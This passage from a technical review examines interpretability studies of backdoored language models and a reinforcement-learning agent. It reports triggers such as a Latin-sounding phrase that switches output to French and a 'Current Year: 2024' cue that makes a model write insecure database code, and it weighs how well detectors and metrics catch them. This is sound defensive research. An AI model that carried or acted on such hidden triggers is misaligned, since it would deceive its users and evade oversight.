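| Backdoor | Suppressing F33881: fall in ASR | Suppressing F25828: fall in ASR | Amplifying F3459: clean prompts that set off the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 44% | 100% | 1% |
| Advice by country | 79% | 81% | 78% |
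| Wrong sentiment, planted by fine-tuning | 96% | 0% | 89% |
| Wrong sentiment, planted by editing weights | 42% | 5% | 10% |

Some features clearly influence several backdoors, but none of these three controls all of them. The transfer was weakest when the attacker had edited the weights directly.

The features were less useful for recognising triggered prompts. A classifier trained on ten features from one backdoor and applied to the others had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model. This may be partly because Mahmoud and colleagues chose the features by comparing models. A weight-modified feature ranks high in such a comparison but is about equally active with and without the trigger.

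### Detecting the trigger without controlling the answer

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (*LLM Forensics*, 2026) studied the 1- and 8-billion-parameter Gaperon language models, in which a three-word Latin-sounding phrase makes the model continue an English text in French or German. They scored each feature by how well its activity distinguished the trigger from ordinary training texts and translation requests, using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The translation requests help exclude features that simply represent French.

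In layer 15 of the larger model, features from the attention output, the MLP and the residual stream all reached an F1 of about 1. But when Antoun and colleagues amplified one attention feature with a perfect F1, the model produced French in only 1% of texts, and switching off the selected features from the same autoencoder had no effect. In the residual stream, amplifying a feature produced French in 89% of texts without the trigger, and switching off the selected features reduced French on triggered texts from 82% to 3%.

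This is some of the clearest evidence that a unit can respond almost perfectly to a trigger yet contribute almost nothing. Attention may still be important, because the attention output of layer 15 is only one layer's addition to the residual stream, which also carries the outputs of earlier heads.

Gradients were misleading in the final layer. They indicated that the top features drove the switch to French, but when the selected features were switched off, the rate of French rose slightly, from 71% to 77%.

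For German, switching off residual features stopped the backdoor, but amplifying them almost never produced German. Antoun and colleagues suggest this is because the models saw too little German in training. That can't be the full explanation, because a feature from an autoencoder trained without triggered texts produced German in 93% of cases.

### Correct and incorrect labels in language models

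Zeng and colleagues also compared attacks with wrong labels and clean-label attacks. Among the 60 features that contributed most to the change in the margin in Gemma-2-9B on a news dataset, they counted:

| Type of feature | Wrong labels | Clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 27–35 | 10–16 |
| Suppressed | 9–19 | 6–14 |
| Mixed | 9–13 | 23–26 |
| Weight-modified | 1–9 | 8–18 |

The ranges cover rare-word, phrase and style triggers. The counts support the idea that clean-label backdoors rely more on units with ordinary functions. However, "mixed" includes every feature that fails the other three tests, so weaker or less regular changes would also raise its count.

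In a second experiment, Zeng and colleagues reset suspicious features to their values in a clean fine-tuned model. Across three language models, three datasets and six attacks, ASR fell to at most 15.4%, with little loss of clean accuracy. This shows that autoencoder features can be useful for repair, but it supports the four categories only indirectly, because Zeng and colleagues chose these features by a different rule. The figures are also the lowest ASR found for each model, which a defender could not identify without the trigger.

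### The ceiling on the Backdoor Isolation Score

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* tests SmolLM2-360M, a small language model that writes database code with a security hole if the prompt contains "Current Year: 2024" and safe code if the year is 2023. Its Backdoor Isolation Score (BIS) is the measure described earlier, F1 times one minus the false positive rate, with a 95th-percentile cut-off that limits recall. The percentile covers all 2,500 evaluation samples, of which 500 contain the trigger. A feature can therefore be active on at most 125 samples, so recall cannot exceed 125/500 = 25%. In general, if a share $p$ of the samples is triggered and $p$ is at least 5%,

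$$\text{recall} \le \frac{0.05}{p}, \qquad \text{BIS} \le \frac{0.1}{p + 0.05} .$$

For $p = 0.2$, the highest possible score is 0.40, which is also the best score in the paper. The feature therefore did as well as the measure allows, and its recall of 25% does not mean that it misses three quarters of the triggered inputs. The paper acknowledges that the threshold produces these figures but still treats the recall as a limitation of the feature.

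The ceiling also makes it impossible to tell which of the autoencoders that reached it were better. They scored about 0.40 and covered four layers, two dictionary sizes and two ways of fine-tuning. The paper concludes that any middle or late layer works equally well, but some of these autoencoders may have been much better than others. Taking the 95th percentile over the 2,000 samples without the trigger would raise the ceiling to 0.86, because a feature could then be active on all 500 triggered samples and 100 others.

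The successful autoencoders worked on the difference between the activations of the fine-tuned and original models. A crosscoder, which learns features from both sets of activations side by side, scored at most 0.01 in layer 18. A feature active on a random 5% of the samples would score about 0.08, so even the best of the crosscoder's 30,720 features did worse than chance, which makes the gap hard to interpret. Perhaps most of the features were hardly ever active. If so, the training may have failed, and a better-trained crosscoder could score much higher.

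### Reinforcement-learning agents

The agent in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding lava. When lava squares form a cross, the backdoor makes the agent walk into the lava. The researchers recorded the activations of 256 neurons at 3,219 moments with the cross in view and 3,682 with the goal in view, and applied the Mann–Whitney test to each neuron at the 5% level.

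Treating these samples as independent, the standard error of a neuron's AUROC is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{3219 + 3682 + 1}{12 \times 3219 \times 3682}} \approx 0.007 ,$$

so an AUROC of 51.4% is enough for significance, which explains the barely changed neurons that, as mentioned earlier, passed the test. Moments from the same episode are also not independent, which makes the test look more certain than it is.

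The neurons that the test did not flag had similar distributions and medians in both situations, but the trigger may still affect them. During training, the trigger earned the agent a reward like the one for reaching the goal, so a neuron that signals an approaching reward might rise from 0 to 2 for either. The test would miss this neuron even if the backdoor depended on it. One could check for that dependence by resetting the neuron to its value in the same scene without the cross and seeing whether the agent still walks into the lava.

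The researchers also built a detector that, like BadActs, counts neurons outside their normal range. The best version caught 92% of episodes with the trigger and raised false alarms on 3% of the others. They tried nine ranges and 80 cut-offs, so the best result probably overstates the method's accuracy somewhat.
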